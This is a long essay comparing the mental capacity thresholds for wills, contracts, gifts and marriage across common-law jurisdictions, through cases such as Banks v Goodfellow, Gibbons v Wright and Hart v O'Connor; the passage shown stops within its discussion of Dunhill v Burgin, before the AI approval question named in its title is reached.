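# How Legal Capacity Thresholds Differ for Wills, Contracts, Gifts and Marriage, and What They Suggest for Approving AI Actions

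## What legal capacity is and how a threshold can vary

In law, capacity is the mental ability a person needs to perform a particular act validly, such as making a will, signing a contract, giving property away or marrying. The threshold for an act is everything the person must be able to understand and do to have capacity for it. English, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand courts assess capacity for the particular act rather than applying a single threshold for all purposes, so the same person may have capacity for one act and lack it for another on the same day.

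On 30 May 1949, an elderly man named Park married at eleven in the morning and signed a will at a quarter to three, according to a paper by the law firm Shoosmiths. A jury later found him incapable of making that will, but the marriage stood. The case report, ICLR's *In The Estate of Park Decd; Park v Park*, records that the jury's finding did not bind the court when it considered his capacity to marry. The same thing can happen today. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a set of proposals from the independent law reform body for England and Wales, describes the capacity required for a will as higher than that required for marriage.

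Part of the reason is that the two acts require a person to understand different things, and part is policy. In *DMM, Re (Alzheimer's: power of attorney)* (2017), Judge Marston of the Court of Protection warned that too high a bar would shut people with impaired capacity out of a married life that everyone else is free to choose. The consequences of lacking capacity also differ. If someone cannot make a will, the intestacy rules still distribute the estate, and the Court of Protection, which decides for people who lack capacity, can make a will on that person's behalf. But nobody can consent to a marriage on another's behalf, so a person who lacks capacity to marry cannot marry at all.

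### Status, outcome and function

Lord Stephens described three ways of judging capacity in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a UK Supreme Court case about whether a man with autism could decide for himself to have sexual relations.

Under a status approach, a person's age, diagnosis or other category decides whether they have capacity, without any assessment of what they can do as an individual. This is crude but convenient, and the law still uses it where a rough rule is good enough. For example, the minimum age for making a will is 18 in England and Wales and 12 in Scotland.

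Under an outcome approach, the assessor looks at the decision itself and treats it as incompetent if it conflicts with the assessor's values or conventional wisdom. People are then free to make only the decisions the assessor would have made for them.

Under the functional approach, capacity depends on how a person reaches a decision. The assessor checks whether she understands in general terms what she is deciding and what will probably follow, and whether she can communicate her choice. Modern English law broadly takes this approach. Lord Stephens tied it to autonomy, saying that someone with capacity has the right to decide unwisely, to suffer the consequences and to become more independent by learning from them. The Australian Law Reform Commission similarly recommended that assessors consider a person's decision-making ability rather than the outcome of the decision, and expect this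 ability to depend on the kind of decision.

The CRPD Committee, the United Nations body that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, has strongly criticized the functional approach. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the Committee grouped all three approaches together as ways in which states take decisions away from disabled people, and said that an impairment must never be a ground for denying legal capacity. JB's lawyers relied on the Convention, but the UK Supreme Court rejected their argument. It held that there is no separate standard for people with disabilities, and that it would not examine whether the United Kingdom had broken a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law.

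The point about a single standard is only partly convincing. English law requires the same mental abilities of everyone, but under the statute that governs most decisions, only a person with an impairment of the mind or brain can be found to lack capacity. Someone without such an impairment keeps the right to decide, even if they decide carelessly and weigh nothing. This line of criticism is also fairly new. According to *Towards the Next Generation of Law* (2022), an article in the *Modern Law Review*, it developed entirely after 1995, when the Law Commission published its final report on mental incapacity.

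### Sections 1 to 3 of the Mental Capacity Act

That statute, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, covers a wide range of financial and personal decisions. But courts still apply an older test when they judge a will after the testator (the person who made it) has died.

Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out five principles. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes the contrary, and whoever alleges a lack of capacity must show that it is more likely than not. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help have failed. The Act's official notes give the examples of finding surroundings in which the person is comfortable and bringing in an expert to help him express his views. A challenger who cannot show that such help came first loses the challenge. An unwise decision does not by itself prove that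 the person could not decide. Anyone who acts for a person without capacity must act in that person's best interests and consider whether a less restrictive course would do.

Under section 2, a person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if, at the time, they cannot make a decision about it for themselves because of an impairment or disturbance in the working of their mind or brain. This may be temporary. Courts first decide whether the person is unable to make the decision, and only then whether the impairment is the cause.

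Section 3 explains what inability means. A person cannot make a decision if he cannot do any one of these four things:

- understand the relevant information, which is the Act's name for the facts and reasonably foreseeable consequences that bear on the decision;
- retain that information;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision.

Under the Act, the explanation a person must understand can use simple language or pictures, they need to remember it only for a short time, and they can communicate by any means. Being able to use or weigh the information is a separate requirement because some people understand the facts but have a disorder that prevents them from acting on them.

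One test therefore applies to every decision under the Act, but the relevant information has to be worked out afresh each time, and it can determine whether a person with the same understanding is found to have capacity. JB understood the mechanics of sex, the risks of pregnancy and disease, and his own right to refuse. He did not understand that a partner must consent throughout and may change her mind. The trial judge asked whether he could *consent to* sexual relations, treated the other person's consent as irrelevant to that question, and declared that he had capacity. The Court of Appeal asked whether he could decide to *engage in* sexual relations, which made the other person's consent clearly relevant, and found reason to believe that he lacked capacity. The Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal.

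Lord Stephens also limited what courts may include in the relevant information. They should not expect a person with an impairment to foresee more consequences, or to analyse them more finely, than people of full capacity ordinarily do. But he also relied on the Act's Code of Practice, under which understanding matters even more when a decision could have serious or grave consequences. These two ideas are in tension, because many people with full capacity make grave decisions without much thought.

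### One act at one time

The rule that capacity is judged separately for each act is older than the statute. Its leading modern statement is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Masterman-Lister v Brutton & Co* (2002). Martin Masterman-Lister suffered a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident in 1980, when he was 17. In 1987 he settled his claim for £76,000 and costs. Ten years later a consultant concluded that he had been incapable of managing his property and affairs ever since the accident. If the consultant was right, the settlement had needed a court's approval, which nobody had sought, and Masterman-Lister could reopen it.

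The medical experts disagreed, and two of them said jointly that some patients with the claimant's test results would have capacity and others would not. His lawyers pointed to lapses in his diaries and letters, including a £500 payment to the Vegan Society and an overstocked freezer. The trial judge saw nothing irrational in the claimant's generosity to a cause that preoccupied him. The judge also gave no weight to the suggestion that the claimant would benefit from trustees, because the doctor who made it "was thinking in terms of wisdom and not understanding". The claimant lost at trial and on appeal. Lord Justice Kennedy accepted that outcomes can reveal a good deal about capacity, but only as evidence of it.

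Kennedy's legal reasoning has mattered more than the result. An injured person might well be able to decide whether to settle a claim but be unable, even with advice, to decide how to look after a large award. It would be wrong to treat that person as incapable from the start of the case. A ruling on capacity in one context therefore does not bind a court considering capacity in another, and a doctor who gives an opinion needs to know which activity it concerns. Capacity can also come and go, and under the Act the question is whether the person can make this particular decision when it needs to be made.

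### Ability, actual understanding and pressure

Lord Justice Chadwick added in the same case that the law requires the capacity to understand a transaction *when someone explains it*, a formula he traced to a House of Lords decision of 1829. In the High Court's *Kicks & Anor v Leigh* (2014), the judge said that a person who failed to understand a gift because nobody had properly explained it does not lack capacity for that reason. The court asks whether she would have understood a full explanation. Evidence of actual understanding does prove capacity, but often there is none. Lord Justice Peter Gibson said in an earlier appeal, quoted at length in the High Court's *Jennifer Baker & Anor v Diane Hewston* (2023), that it would be absurd to demand such evidence in every case.

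Actual understanding falls under a separate requirement for wills, called knowledge and approval, which means that the testator knew and approved what the will says. Suppose a woman of sound mind signs her will without noticing that the solicitor typed the wrong nephew's name. She had capacity to make a will, but she did not know and approve the gift to that nephew.

Undue influence is pressure or abuse of trust that makes an act invalid even if the person had capacity and understood the act. For example, a son who bullies his dependent mother until she signs may get a will that she understands but does not want. To challenge a will on this ground, the challenger must currently prove coercion, meaning pressure that overpowered the testator's mind without persuading her. The Law Commission considers this too hard to prove, because the pressure usually happens in private and the testator, who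 would be the best witness, is dead. It suspects that some families plead a lack of knowledge and approval when their real complaint is undue influence. It wants courts to be able to infer undue influence where there are reasonable grounds to suspect it.

A person challenging a gift between living people can already get more help. In *Kicks*, the grandchildren challenged the transfer of £292,899.92, the proceeds of their grandmother's house, to an account held by her daughter and son-in-law. They argued that their grandmother lacked capacity or, alternatively, that she placed trust in her daughter and the transfer called for an explanation. If a court accepts both parts of the alternative argument, it presumes undue influence, and the recipient must rebut that presumption.

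### Five things that can vary

The law can add safeguards to an act without requiring more understanding, by putting the burden of proof on the other side, requiring witnesses, or making the act easier to undo. The later sections compare the acts on five features that can differ between them.

1. The content of the threshold is the set of facts and consequences that the person must be able to understand. In JB's case the addition of one fact, that the other person must consent, reversed the answer.

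2. The degree of understanding is how well the person must be able to understand those facts and consequences. In *Re C*, a case reported in 1994, a judge had to decide whether a man with paranoid schizophrenia could refuse the amputation of an infected leg. As Chadwick recounted in *Masterman-Lister*, the judge would not settle for an ability to grasp the treatment in broad terms. He asked whether the man *sufficiently* understood its nature, purpose and effects.

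3. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence on capacity is not good enough. That matters a great deal where experts split or the person has died. The Act places the burden on whoever denies capacity. The case law on wills reaches a similar position by a longer route: once a will meets the formal requirements and appears rational, the challenger has to produce enough evidence to cast doubt on the testator's capacity.

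4. The effect of failure may be that the act is void or that it is voidable. A void act never had legal effect; a voidable act stands until someone entitled to do so has it set aside. Chadwick listed wills, deeds made for nothing in return, marriages and consents to medical treatment as void without capacity. A contract is only voidable, and only if the other party knew of the incapacity, which protects people who dealt in good faith. His list needs correcting on marriage, which in modern English law is voidable for want of capacity. That is why, as the Law Commission warns, even a marriage without capacity revokes an earlier will. Litigation has a rule of its own: steps taken by a person without capacity have no effect unless the court orders otherwise, and Kennedy could not imagine a court refusing to rescue a settlement made in good faith and without obvious disadvantage.

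5. Formalities are the outward steps an act requires. An English will must be in writing, and the testator must sign it in the presence of two witnesses, who sign as well. Without these steps it fails, however sound the testator's mind and however plain her wishes. Most contracts need nothing of the kind. Formalities do not measure anyone's understanding, but they slow people down, and they supply witnesses who can later give evidence about how the testator made the will. For the same reason a witness who stands to inherit under the will normally loses the gift.

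## Wills: Banks v Goodfellow (1870)

John Banks signed his will before witnesses on 27 December 1863. Nobody disputed the formalities, but in *Banks v. Goodfellow* (1870) the Court of Queen's Bench had to decide whether he had been mentally capable of making the will. He had been in the county lunatic asylum as early as 1841. After his discharge he often believed that devils were pursuing him and that he could see them. He also believed that a man named Featherstone Alexander was molesting him, although Alexander had been dead for some years, and any mention of the name threw him into violent excitement. The court upheld the will. English judges still use the test that the Chief Justice, Sir Alexander Cockburn, set out in the judgment, though the Law Commission now wants to replace it.

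The trial evidence on Banks's capacity was mixed. From September 1863 he had a series of epileptic fits, and the doctor who treated him thought him insane and incapable of business throughout. But on 2 December, the day he gave instructions for the will, Banks worked out that his cottages brought in £80 a year and offered them to his agent, Tolson, on a seven-year lease at £76. When Tolson offered him a cheque for some of the rent he had collected, Banks objected that there was no bank nearby. He brought out a will from 1838, which benefited a sister who had since died, and asked for his property to go to his niece, Margaret Goodfellow, instead.

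Margaret lived with Banks and was his heir-at-law, the relative who would inherit his land if he left no will. The will mattered only because she died in 1867, under age and unmarried. If it was valid, the property went to her heir, who was not a blood relation of Banks; otherwise it went to Banks's family, and the relative who would then inherit sued. The jury upheld the will, and the challenger asked for a new trial, arguing that the judge should have told the jury that a dormant delusion was enough to make Banks incapable of making a will.

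### The stricter rule

The challenger had recent authority for this. In *Waring v Waring* the Privy Council had treated the mind as indivisible, and Lord Penzance followed it in *Smith v Tebbitt*. On that view, a delusion about anything made the whole mind unsound, so the person could not make a will, however clearly they thought about everything else. Cockburn did not feel bound by either case, because both testators had wide-ranging delusions that had plainly influenced their wills, and the judges could have rejected those wills without the doctrine. According to the law firm Stewarts, in *Do delusions affect testamentary capacity*, the testator in *Smith v Tebbitt* believed she was the Holy Ghost.

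Cockburn argued from common experience, without claiming to know what the mind is made of, that memory, affection, reason and moral sense are different faculties, and that illness can damage one and spare the rest. That alone does not show that a partly disordered person should be free to make a will, so he considered why the law excludes anyone. The only good reason, he thought, is that some people cannot take into account the things that ought to guide a will. He concluded that a disorder that leaves this ability intact, and cannot affect the gifts in the will, is no reason to take the right away, and that doing so would only make a serious affliction worse.

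Cockburn also argued that the law should treat mental disease consistently with other causes of mental weakness. Judges already upheld the wills of people whose minds had weakened with age or physical illness, provided they could still understand their property and their relatives' claims. He accepted that a delusion is far more likely than mere weakness to turn someone against their own family. He therefore said courts should initially presume against the will of someone with delusions and regard it with great distrust, especially if it cut out close relatives. But the will should stand if a jury was satisfied that the delusion had not affected it.

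Neither of Banks's delusions had anything to do with his niece or his property, so the court refused a new trial.

### The act and its effects

Under Cockburn's four-part test, a testator must understand the nature and effects of making a will and the extent of his property, be able to appreciate the claims to which he ought to give effect, and be free from any disorder of the mind that influences the gifts in the will.

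To satisfy the first part, a testator must be able to understand that the document will give away what she owns when she dies, and who will get it. She does not have to follow the drafting. Cockburn quoted an American judge who said a testator need not view the will "with the eye of a lawyer".

In *Simon v Byford* (2014), the Court of Appeal considered how far a testator must understand a will's effects. Constance Simon made the disputed will at her 88th birthday party, when she had mild to moderate dementia. According to Law Journals' *Simon v Byford & ors*, a remark about inheritance tax made her determined to give her assets to her children equally and immediately. When one of them explained that her existing will favoured her son Robert, she insisted on a new will as well. She refused to see a solicitor, and a guest who had once been a legal secretary prepared the will using a form on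 a CD. Mrs Simon heard it read aloud three times before she signed.

Robert was managing director of the family company, and the old will would have given him the benefit of his mother's shares in it. They made up only 0.04% of the company, but he said that, added to his own 24.99%, they would have let him avoid deadlock. He argued that his mother could not validly decide to split the shares without understanding this, and that she could no longer reconstruct her reasons for favouring him.

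Mental Capacity Law and Policy's commentary *Simon v Byford* (2014) quotes Lord Justice Lewison's answer. A testator must be able to understand the immediate consequences of the will, but need not be able to understand the collateral ones. Otherwise Mrs Simon would have needed to know what Robert owned as well as what she owned. It also did not matter that she had forgotten her earlier reasons, because capacity depends on the potential to understand, not on memory. Lewison said he had once known the formula for Hooke's law and would now have to look it up. Mrs Simon could have asked to see her old will and would have understood it, but she chose not to ask.

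Immediate and collateral consequences will sometimes be hard to tell apart. For Robert, the shares mattered only for control of the company. But few healthy testators consider how their gifts affect other people's holdings, so a court that required this of Mrs Simon would have held her to a higher standard than it holds them.

### The extent of the property

In *Matter of Khazaneh* (2006), the Surrogate's Court, New York County, had to decide how precisely a testator must know what he owns. Abbas Khazaneh was a wealthy businessman who had fled Iran during the revolution. In 1993 he made a will leaving everything to his wife in trust and then to their children. He deliberately left out Kaveh, his son from another marriage.

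Kaveh conceded that his father had been fully competent but argued that New York law separately requires a testator to know what the estate is worth in money. Khazaneh had given his lawyer only the book value of the family's diamond companies, $2.8 million for the main one, and Kaveh said they were worth far more.

Judge Kristin Booth Glen held that a testator does not have to know the exact value of the property. Courts look for an awareness of its general nature and extent, so nobody has to commission valuations before making a will. The court in the leading New York case wrote that the testator must "know" the nature and extent of the property, but Glen pointed out that it had actually asked whether she was capable of understanding it. Khazaneh also planned to give away his shares during his lifetime, so their exact value hardly mattered to the will.

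In one earlier case that Glen reviewed, a man did not know the exact size of his estate, but he knew that it consisted of bank accounts and veterans' funds, and he had managed his own finances until a few weeks before he died. Glen cited the case to show that a testator need not know precise values. In another case, a woman believed that she had $10,000 but had more than $650,000, including over $30,000 in cash lying around her house. An error that large is evidence that a person cannot understand her own affairs, but forgetting a single asset is not. Mrs Simon may have forgotten that she owned a flat, but the Court of Appeal saw no reason to think that she would have failed to understand her estate if reminded.

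### The claims of others

Cockburn required a testator to be able to consider the claims to which he "ought" to give effect, including any he then rejects. The word "ought" did not create a duty to provide for the family, since English law at the time let people leave their property to anyone.

He drew on *Harwood v Baker*, an 1840 decision of the Privy Council. A dying man, too ill to use his mind unless roused, had left everything to his second wife. For the will to be valid, he had to know that he was giving it all to her, and also be capable of remembering the relatives he was leaving out, understanding their claims on him and deliberately deciding to exclude them. So even a simple will that leaves everything to one person requires the testator to think about people it does not mention. The judges were particularly worried about a testator whose mind was too weak to consider more than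 one person, when that person might be the one at the bedside.

Khazaneh plainly met this standard. He told his lawyer that he had not heard from Kaveh for 20 years until the previous year, and that he owed Kaveh nothing under Iranian law.

The Privy Council added that an unjust will is still valid if the testator had capacity, although the injustice may be evidence about whether he did. Judges and juries may not always keep to this. Glen cited research which found that a will's fairness to the family carries more weight in practice than direct evidence of how well the testator could think. Cockburn himself counted it in favour of Banks's will that it benefited a niece Banks loved. This is the part of the test where courts can most easily apply the outcome approach, which English law officially rejects.

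A person may also be able to list their assets and relatives and still be unable to decide who should get what. George Key was 89, and his wife of 65 years had been dead for a week, when a solicitor took his instructions for a new will. According to Mental Health Law Online's *Key v Key* (2010), Mr Justice Briggs found that grief had left Key unable to make the decisions a will requires, and refused to uphold the will. Depression, including depression after a bereavement, is more likely to affect decision-making than comprehension. Briggs called taking this into account a slight development of the *Banks* test, which had been mainly about understanding, and said modern psychiatry made it necessary.

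### A disorder that shapes the gifts

The fourth part of the test requires that no disorder of the testator's mind "poison his affections, pervert his sense of right", or lead to a gift he would not otherwise have made. The disorder must therefore have influenced the will to invalidate it. Banks's delusions about evil spirits did not affect his choice of heir. In the earlier case of *Dew v Clark*, by contrast, a man disinherited his daughter because, according to Stewarts, he believed that she was "the devil incarnate".

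A modern example is *Kostic v Chaplin* (2007), in which Mr Kostic had left his entire estate to the Conservative Party. Withers explain in *How an insane delusion can threaten the validity of a will* that he believed his family were involved in a global conspiracy from which only Margaret Thatcher could save him. The New Law Journal reported that the challenge to his wills succeeded. Many people of sound mind leave money to political parties, so the gift alone would not have been enough to invalidate them. The wills failed because the delusion explained both why he chose the party and why he passed over his relatives.

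The link does not have to be that explicit. Cockburn gave the example of a man who believes that people are persecuting him and leaves out a child he should have provided for. It is reasonable to infer that the illness influenced the will, even if he never named the child as one of his enemies.

Courts also have to separate delusions from ordinary mistakes and grudges. Mental Health Law Online's *Clitheroe v Bond* (2021) records the High Court's definition of a delusion as a false belief that is irrational and fixed. The challenger does not have to prove that nobody could have reasoned the testator out of the belief if there is another way to show that it was fixed. This relaxation is sensible because often nobody tried to argue with the testator before she died.

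### Dementia and memory tests

In dementia cases the parties often have medical records, and sometimes scores on memory tests. The High Court of Justice's *Scammell & Anor v Farmer* (2008) shows how much weight a judge may give them. Doctors diagnosed Irene Scammell with early Alzheimer's disease in 2001. According to her daughter Lynda, Irene's 1995 will left her house to her two granddaughters. In January 2003 Irene signed a new will that left the granddaughters £4,000 between them and raised Lynda's share from about £30,000 to about £215,000.

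A psychiatrist and a nurse had given her the Mini Mental State Examination, which is marked out of 30 and includes answering questions about the date, recalling three objects and spelling "world" backwards. A score of 27 or more is acceptable, and 20 to 26 is in the range for mild dementia. She scored 22 and 21 in late 2001, then 27 in April 2002 after starting medication. She scored 23 in October 2002, before the new will, and 23 again in April 2003, after it.

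The judge, Stephen Smith QC, upheld the will. He did not find the test scores alarming, and he said the tests measured a different ability. Nobody had checked whether she could name her immediate family or understand the extent of her estate. The psychiatrist himself said he could not form an opinion from the records on her capacity to make a will.

The judge therefore looked to other evidence. Irene had considered the change for more than six months and discussed it with her sister. She wrote a good letter during that time, and her partner, who supported the granddaughters' case, agreed that she knew her own mind. An experienced solicitor was also satisfied that she clearly had capacity, and nobody challenged his evidence. His evidence looks weaker than the judge suggested. The first meeting took at most 24 minutes, including the time spent dictating a note of it, and Lynda was in the room.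 Nobody told the solicitor about Irene's Alzheimer's, and he said that knowing about it would have put him on his guard.

*Fischer v Diffley* (2013) had the opposite outcome. Louise Beck, who had dementia, signed two wills in favour of her former tenants and neighbours. WTLR's *Fischer v Diffley & anr* (2014), a law report, records that a friend prepared both. He claimed that they were part of a scheme to discourage her German relatives from challenging them, but the evidence suggested that she could not have designed or understood the scheme. There was no evidence that she had given him instructions or received legal advice, and her own name was misspelled.

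Three medical experts thought it highly unlikely that she had capacity, and the judge agreed. His reasons followed the parts of the *Banks* test. She may have understood that she was signing an important document, but she probably did not know what her assets were and could not appreciate her relatives' claims. 39 Essex Chambers' *Fischer v Diffley* points out that he also relied on the Mental Capacity Act, which Smith had refused to apply in *Scammell*.

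A diagnosis or a score out of 30 could not settle these cases, because neither measures what a testator must be able to do. Irene Scammell could describe her family to a solicitor, give a rough upper limit for her estate and explain to her sister why she had changed her mind. Nobody could produce similar evidence for Louise Beck.

American courts also tend to prefer the evidence of people who met the testator. Reyman and Shankar (2015), in *Retrospective Assessment of Testamentary Capacity*, discuss a Pennsylvania case about Albert Nalaschi, who, a month before he signed his will, wrote a cheque for $23,000 instead of $2,300. A doctor who had only read the records concluded that he had dementia and was not competent. The court upheld the will. It described the threshold as low and relied on lawyers and others who had dealt with him around the time he signed.

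A testator whose condition is getting worse may sign a valid will after losing capacity. The rule comes from *Parker v Felgate* (1883), and the High Court set out its conditions in *White v Philips* (2017). The testator must have had capacity when he gave the instructions, and the will must follow them. When he signs, he must remember giving instructions and believe that the document carries them out.

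### The burden of proof and the golden rule

*White v Philips* also sets out how the burden of proof moves, following Briggs's judgment in the *Key* case:

1. Whoever puts the will forward begins with the burden of proving capacity.
2. If the testator signed it with the proper formalities and it appears rational, the court presumes capacity.
3. The challenger must then produce evidence that raises a real doubt.
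4. If the challenger does this, the person putting the will forward has to prove capacity after all.

The fourth step matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the will then fails once there is a real doubt about capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act, the burden stays on the person who denies capacity, so the decision would stand on the same evidence. In Pennsylvania, too, the challenger has to prove that the testator lacked capacity.

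It is harder to raise a real doubt about capacity when an experienced independent lawyer drafted the will. In *Hawes v Burgess* (2013), Lord Justice Mummery said that if such a lawyer had met the testator and thought the testator understood the will, courts should set it aside only on the clearest evidence of incapacity. This gives lawyers' impressions a good deal of weight, but *Scammell* shows that an impression may rest on very little information.

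The "golden rule" is meant to produce better evidence. In 1975 Mr Justice Templeman said that when a solicitor draws up a will for someone who is old or has been seriously ill, a doctor should witness or approve it and record an examination of the testator. The solicitor should also look at any earlier will and discuss the changes with the client. Templeman called this "the golden if tactless rule", presumably because asking for a doctor's involvement may offend the client.

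The rule is guidance for solicitors, not a condition of validity. A court can reject a will that a doctor approved, or uphold one without a doctor's approval. Tanfield Chambers' *Burns v Burns* reports that the solicitor in that case did not know of the rule, and the trial judge still upheld the will. Law Journals report that the appeal failed. Irene Scammell's solicitor had asked a doctor to assess a client's capacity only four or five times in his career, and said that reports were never easy to get.

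The rule exists to prevent or at least narrow disputes, which can be ruinously expensive. In the National Archives' *John Keith Clitheroe v Susan Jane Bond*, the daughter's costs alone came to well over half the value of the estate, although she and her brother were really fighting over only half of it.

### Why the bar is modest

A testator who chooses badly still keeps her property while she is alive, and she can revoke the will. The testator in *Baker v Hewston* made six wills in about a decade, in which he cut out one of his sons, put him back and cut him out again. The High Court attributed this to caprice, not a lack of capacity. Revocation offers less protection in dementia cases, however, because it also requires capacity, which the testator may have lost by the time she has second thoughts.

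Rejecting a will can also do harm. Cockburn thought that people generally distribute their property better than a fixed legal rule could, because some relatives are needier or more deserving than others, and a friend or faithful servant may have a claim too. He also quoted the American judge Chancellor Kent, who observed that old people are often neglected and that control over their property is one of their best means of commanding attention. Other American judges Cockburn cited pointed out that most people think about their wills for years, which makes the decision easier than unfamiliar business. Glen took it as settled that a will requires less capacity than a contract, though English judges have said that a will always requires a high degree of understanding.

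The comparison with intestacy fits Louise Beck, whose estate passed under the intestacy rules once her wills had failed, but it does not fit every case. If Mrs Simon's birthday will had failed, her estate would have passed under her 1996 will. The choice there was between two wills by the same person, so a general preference for wills over fixed rules does not favour the later one. The better reason for favouring it is that someone who still has capacity is entitled to change her mind.

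## Contracts: Gibbons v Wright, Ortelere and Hart v O'Connor

People who inherit under a will have usually given nothing in return, so they lose nothing they paid for if a court rejects the will. The other party to a contract may have handed over money or turned down other offers because of it, and often cannot tell that the person they are dealing with has dementia. Courts therefore have to decide both what someone must be able to understand to make a contract and who bears the loss when that person could not understand it and nobody noticed.

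### The Gibbons sisters

The High Court of Australia's *Gibbons v. Wright* (1954) concerned land in Hobart, Tasmania. Two sisters, Olinda and Ethel Rose Gibbons, and their brother Gustav owned it as joint tenants, so the last of them to die would own all of it. Gustav died in 1943, and the sisters made his widow, Bessie, a joint tenant in his place. In 1944 each sister mortgaged her interest in part of the land to a solicitor, Reginald Wright, for a loan of £10, and in 1945 each transferred her share of the rest to the other. These transactions ended the joint tenancy and left each of the three women with a separate third.

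Both sisters died in 1946. Bessie claimed all the land as the last survivor, arguing that the sisters had lacked the capacity to make the mortgages and the transfer. A jury agreed that neither could have understood those documents, but found that Ethel had understood the earlier ones that made Bessie a joint owner.

The judges in *Gibbons v Wright* said that the law does not prescribe "any fixed standard of sanity" for all transactions. Each party must be able to understand the general nature of the particular transaction when someone explains it. They took this requirement from *Ball v Mannin*, an 1829 House of Lords decision to which Lord Justice Chadwick later traced the same formula. A lawyer in that case had argued that only idiocy, a total absence of reason, could invalidate a deed, but the Lords did not support this argument.

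The general nature of a transaction usually means the broad operation of the document, but it can include a wider plan that the document serves. The sisters had to be able to understand that the last survivor would no longer take everything, and that each of them would have a third, which would pass to her estate if she still owned it when she died. Nobody could have learned this from the wording of a £10 mortgage. By contrast, the Court of Appeal did not require Constance Simon to understand how her will would affect control of the family company. That effect depended on what her son already owned, whereas the Gibbons mortgages changed what the sisters themselves owned, and it is hard to think of another reason for making them.

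Bessie nevertheless lost. The court held that the mortgages and the transfer were at most voidable, so they remained valid until the sisters, or their representatives after their deaths, chose to set them aside. The sisters never did, and neither did their executor, Wright, the solicitor who had lent them the £10. Wright's counsel told the court that Bessie's side had expressly admitted his good faith, though his position as both lender and executor looks uncomfortable.

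The High Court of Australia rejected the argument that such documents are void because a contract needs both parties' agreement and a person of unsound mind cannot agree. A document is void if the person never meant to sign it, as when she writes her name while sleepwalking, but someone who means to sign has signed even if she cannot understand what the document does. Her complaint is instead that the other party knew about her condition and should not be allowed to hold her to the bargain. The court made an exception for powers of attorney, which it treated as void.

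### What the other party knew

This emphasis on the other party began as an exception to an older rule. For centuries English courts would not let an adult plead his own insanity, on the principle that nobody should be allowed to "stultify himself". They later allowed the plea if the other party had known of the insanity. The old rule faded during the nineteenth century, but the knowledge requirement remained.

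In *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892), a lender sued a man who had signed a promissory note as surety, promising to pay if the borrower did not. The jury found that he had been insane when he signed, but made no finding about whether the lender knew. Lord Esher said in the Court of Appeal that the contract bound the man unless he proved both that he had been incapable of understanding it and that the lender knew this. Lawyers now generally accept that it is enough if the other party ought to have known of the incapacity, as Lady Hale noted in the UK Supreme Court's *Dunhill v Burgin* (2014).

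A person who wants to escape a contract must prove both her own incapacity and something about the other party's state of mind. This is a much heavier burden than for a will, where a challenger need only raise a real doubt to shift the burden of proof.

Lord Justice Lopes had spoken in *Imperial Loan* of avoiding a "fair contract", which made it possible to argue that an unfair one was different. The New Zealand courts took up this argument in *Archer v Cutler* (1980), which McKendrick (2022) describes in detail in *Incapacity*, a chapter of a contract law textbook. A landowner wanted his neighbour's land because it would solve a problem with access to his own. She suggested $15,000, but he thought $17,000 would be fairer and offered that. The land was worth at least $24,000 to a seller who knew its value. He did not realise that she had advanced senile dementia. The judge held that she could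 avoid the sale because it was unfair to her, even though the buyer had behaved honestly.

Five years later the Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, rejected this rule in *Hart v O'Connor*. Jack O'Connor, aged 83, agreed to sell farmland that he held as trustee of his father's estate, at a market value to be set by an independent valuer. O'Connor was of unsound mind, but the buyer, Hart, did not know this, and O'Connor appeared to have his own solicitor advising him. Members of O'Connor's family challenged the sale, and the New Zealand courts found its terms unfair.

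Lord Brightman distinguished two kinds of unfairness in contracts. A contract may be made unfairly, for example because one party exploited the other's weakness, or its terms may favour one side. Courts have long set contracts aside for exploitation, but they do not rescue a sane person just because she made a poor bargain. He thought it illogical to do so for someone whose incapacity nobody could see. Such a person's contract had to meet the same standards as everyone else's, so Hart could keep the land.

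Under this approach, the woman with dementia in *Archer* would have had to sell for at least $7,000 less than her land was worth. Lord Brightman's logic works if the only concern is whether the buyer did anything wrong, but it is less persuasive if the seller's welfare also matters. An honest buyer who has to return undervalued land for a refund loses a windfall, although he may also have made plans around the purchase.

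### Why the rule protects trade, and who pays for it

The rule fits how courts treat contracts generally. A contract binds a person to what she appears to have agreed to, whatever her state of mind, because the other party can only act on appearances. Without some protection, an innocent buyer could lose a house years later over medical evidence he never had a chance to see.

The legal scholar Peter Birks thought the rule also protected older people. If sellers and lenders feared that courts might set aside any older person's contract, they would insist on supervision or refuse to deal with her. But Birks did not think this justified *Hart*. He suggested that an incapable person should recover her property if the other party knew of her incapacity or if she sold it for less than its value, which is close to the New Zealand rule.

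McKendrick adds that if the law lets honest buyers keep what they obtained from people with dementia, worried children may seek powers of attorney and take over their parents' finances. A rule meant to preserve old people's independence could then reduce it. He tentatively prefers the Scottish approach, under which incapacity alone invalidates a contract, whatever the other party knew. Children probably don't respond to contract law in this way, since few are likely to have heard of *Hart*, but they do respond to stories of parents losing money.

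Because the rule requires that the other party knew of the incapacity, judges may also be tempted to find that they did. In a 1984 case, Lady Ayres, who had senile dementia, sold paintings for a fraction of their value to a man who visited her while she was alone at home. He denied knowing about her condition, but the judge inferred that he must have known and set the sales aside. McKendrick thinks this arguably strained the evidence. However, a visitor who talks with someone long enough to buy her paintings has a fair chance of noticing dementia, and the very low price makes his denial harder to believe. The terms of a bargain can therefore matter as evidence of knowledge even under the rule in *Hart*.

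By contrast, English law generally lets a child escape a contract even if the adult had no way of knowing her age. In *R Leslie Ltd v Sheill* (1914), a boy borrowed £400 from moneylenders by pretending to be an adult, and they could not get it back. Birks's explanation is that children, unlike adults, need credit only for necessities. Lady Hale also pointed out that it is much easier to find out whether someone is a child than whether she lacks capacity.

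### When a court has to approve: Dunhill v Burgin

English law departs from the rule about knowledge when a person who lacks capacity settles a legal claim. In 1999 a motorcyclist, Mr Burgin, hit Joanne Dunhill as she crossed a dual carriageway in Yorkshire, causing a severe head injury. Her lawyers limited her claim to £50,000. On the day of the trial in 2003 one of her witnesses did not arrive, and she settled for £12,500. Assuming Burgin was fully liable, her later advisers valued the claim at more than £2 million and his valued it at around £800,000.

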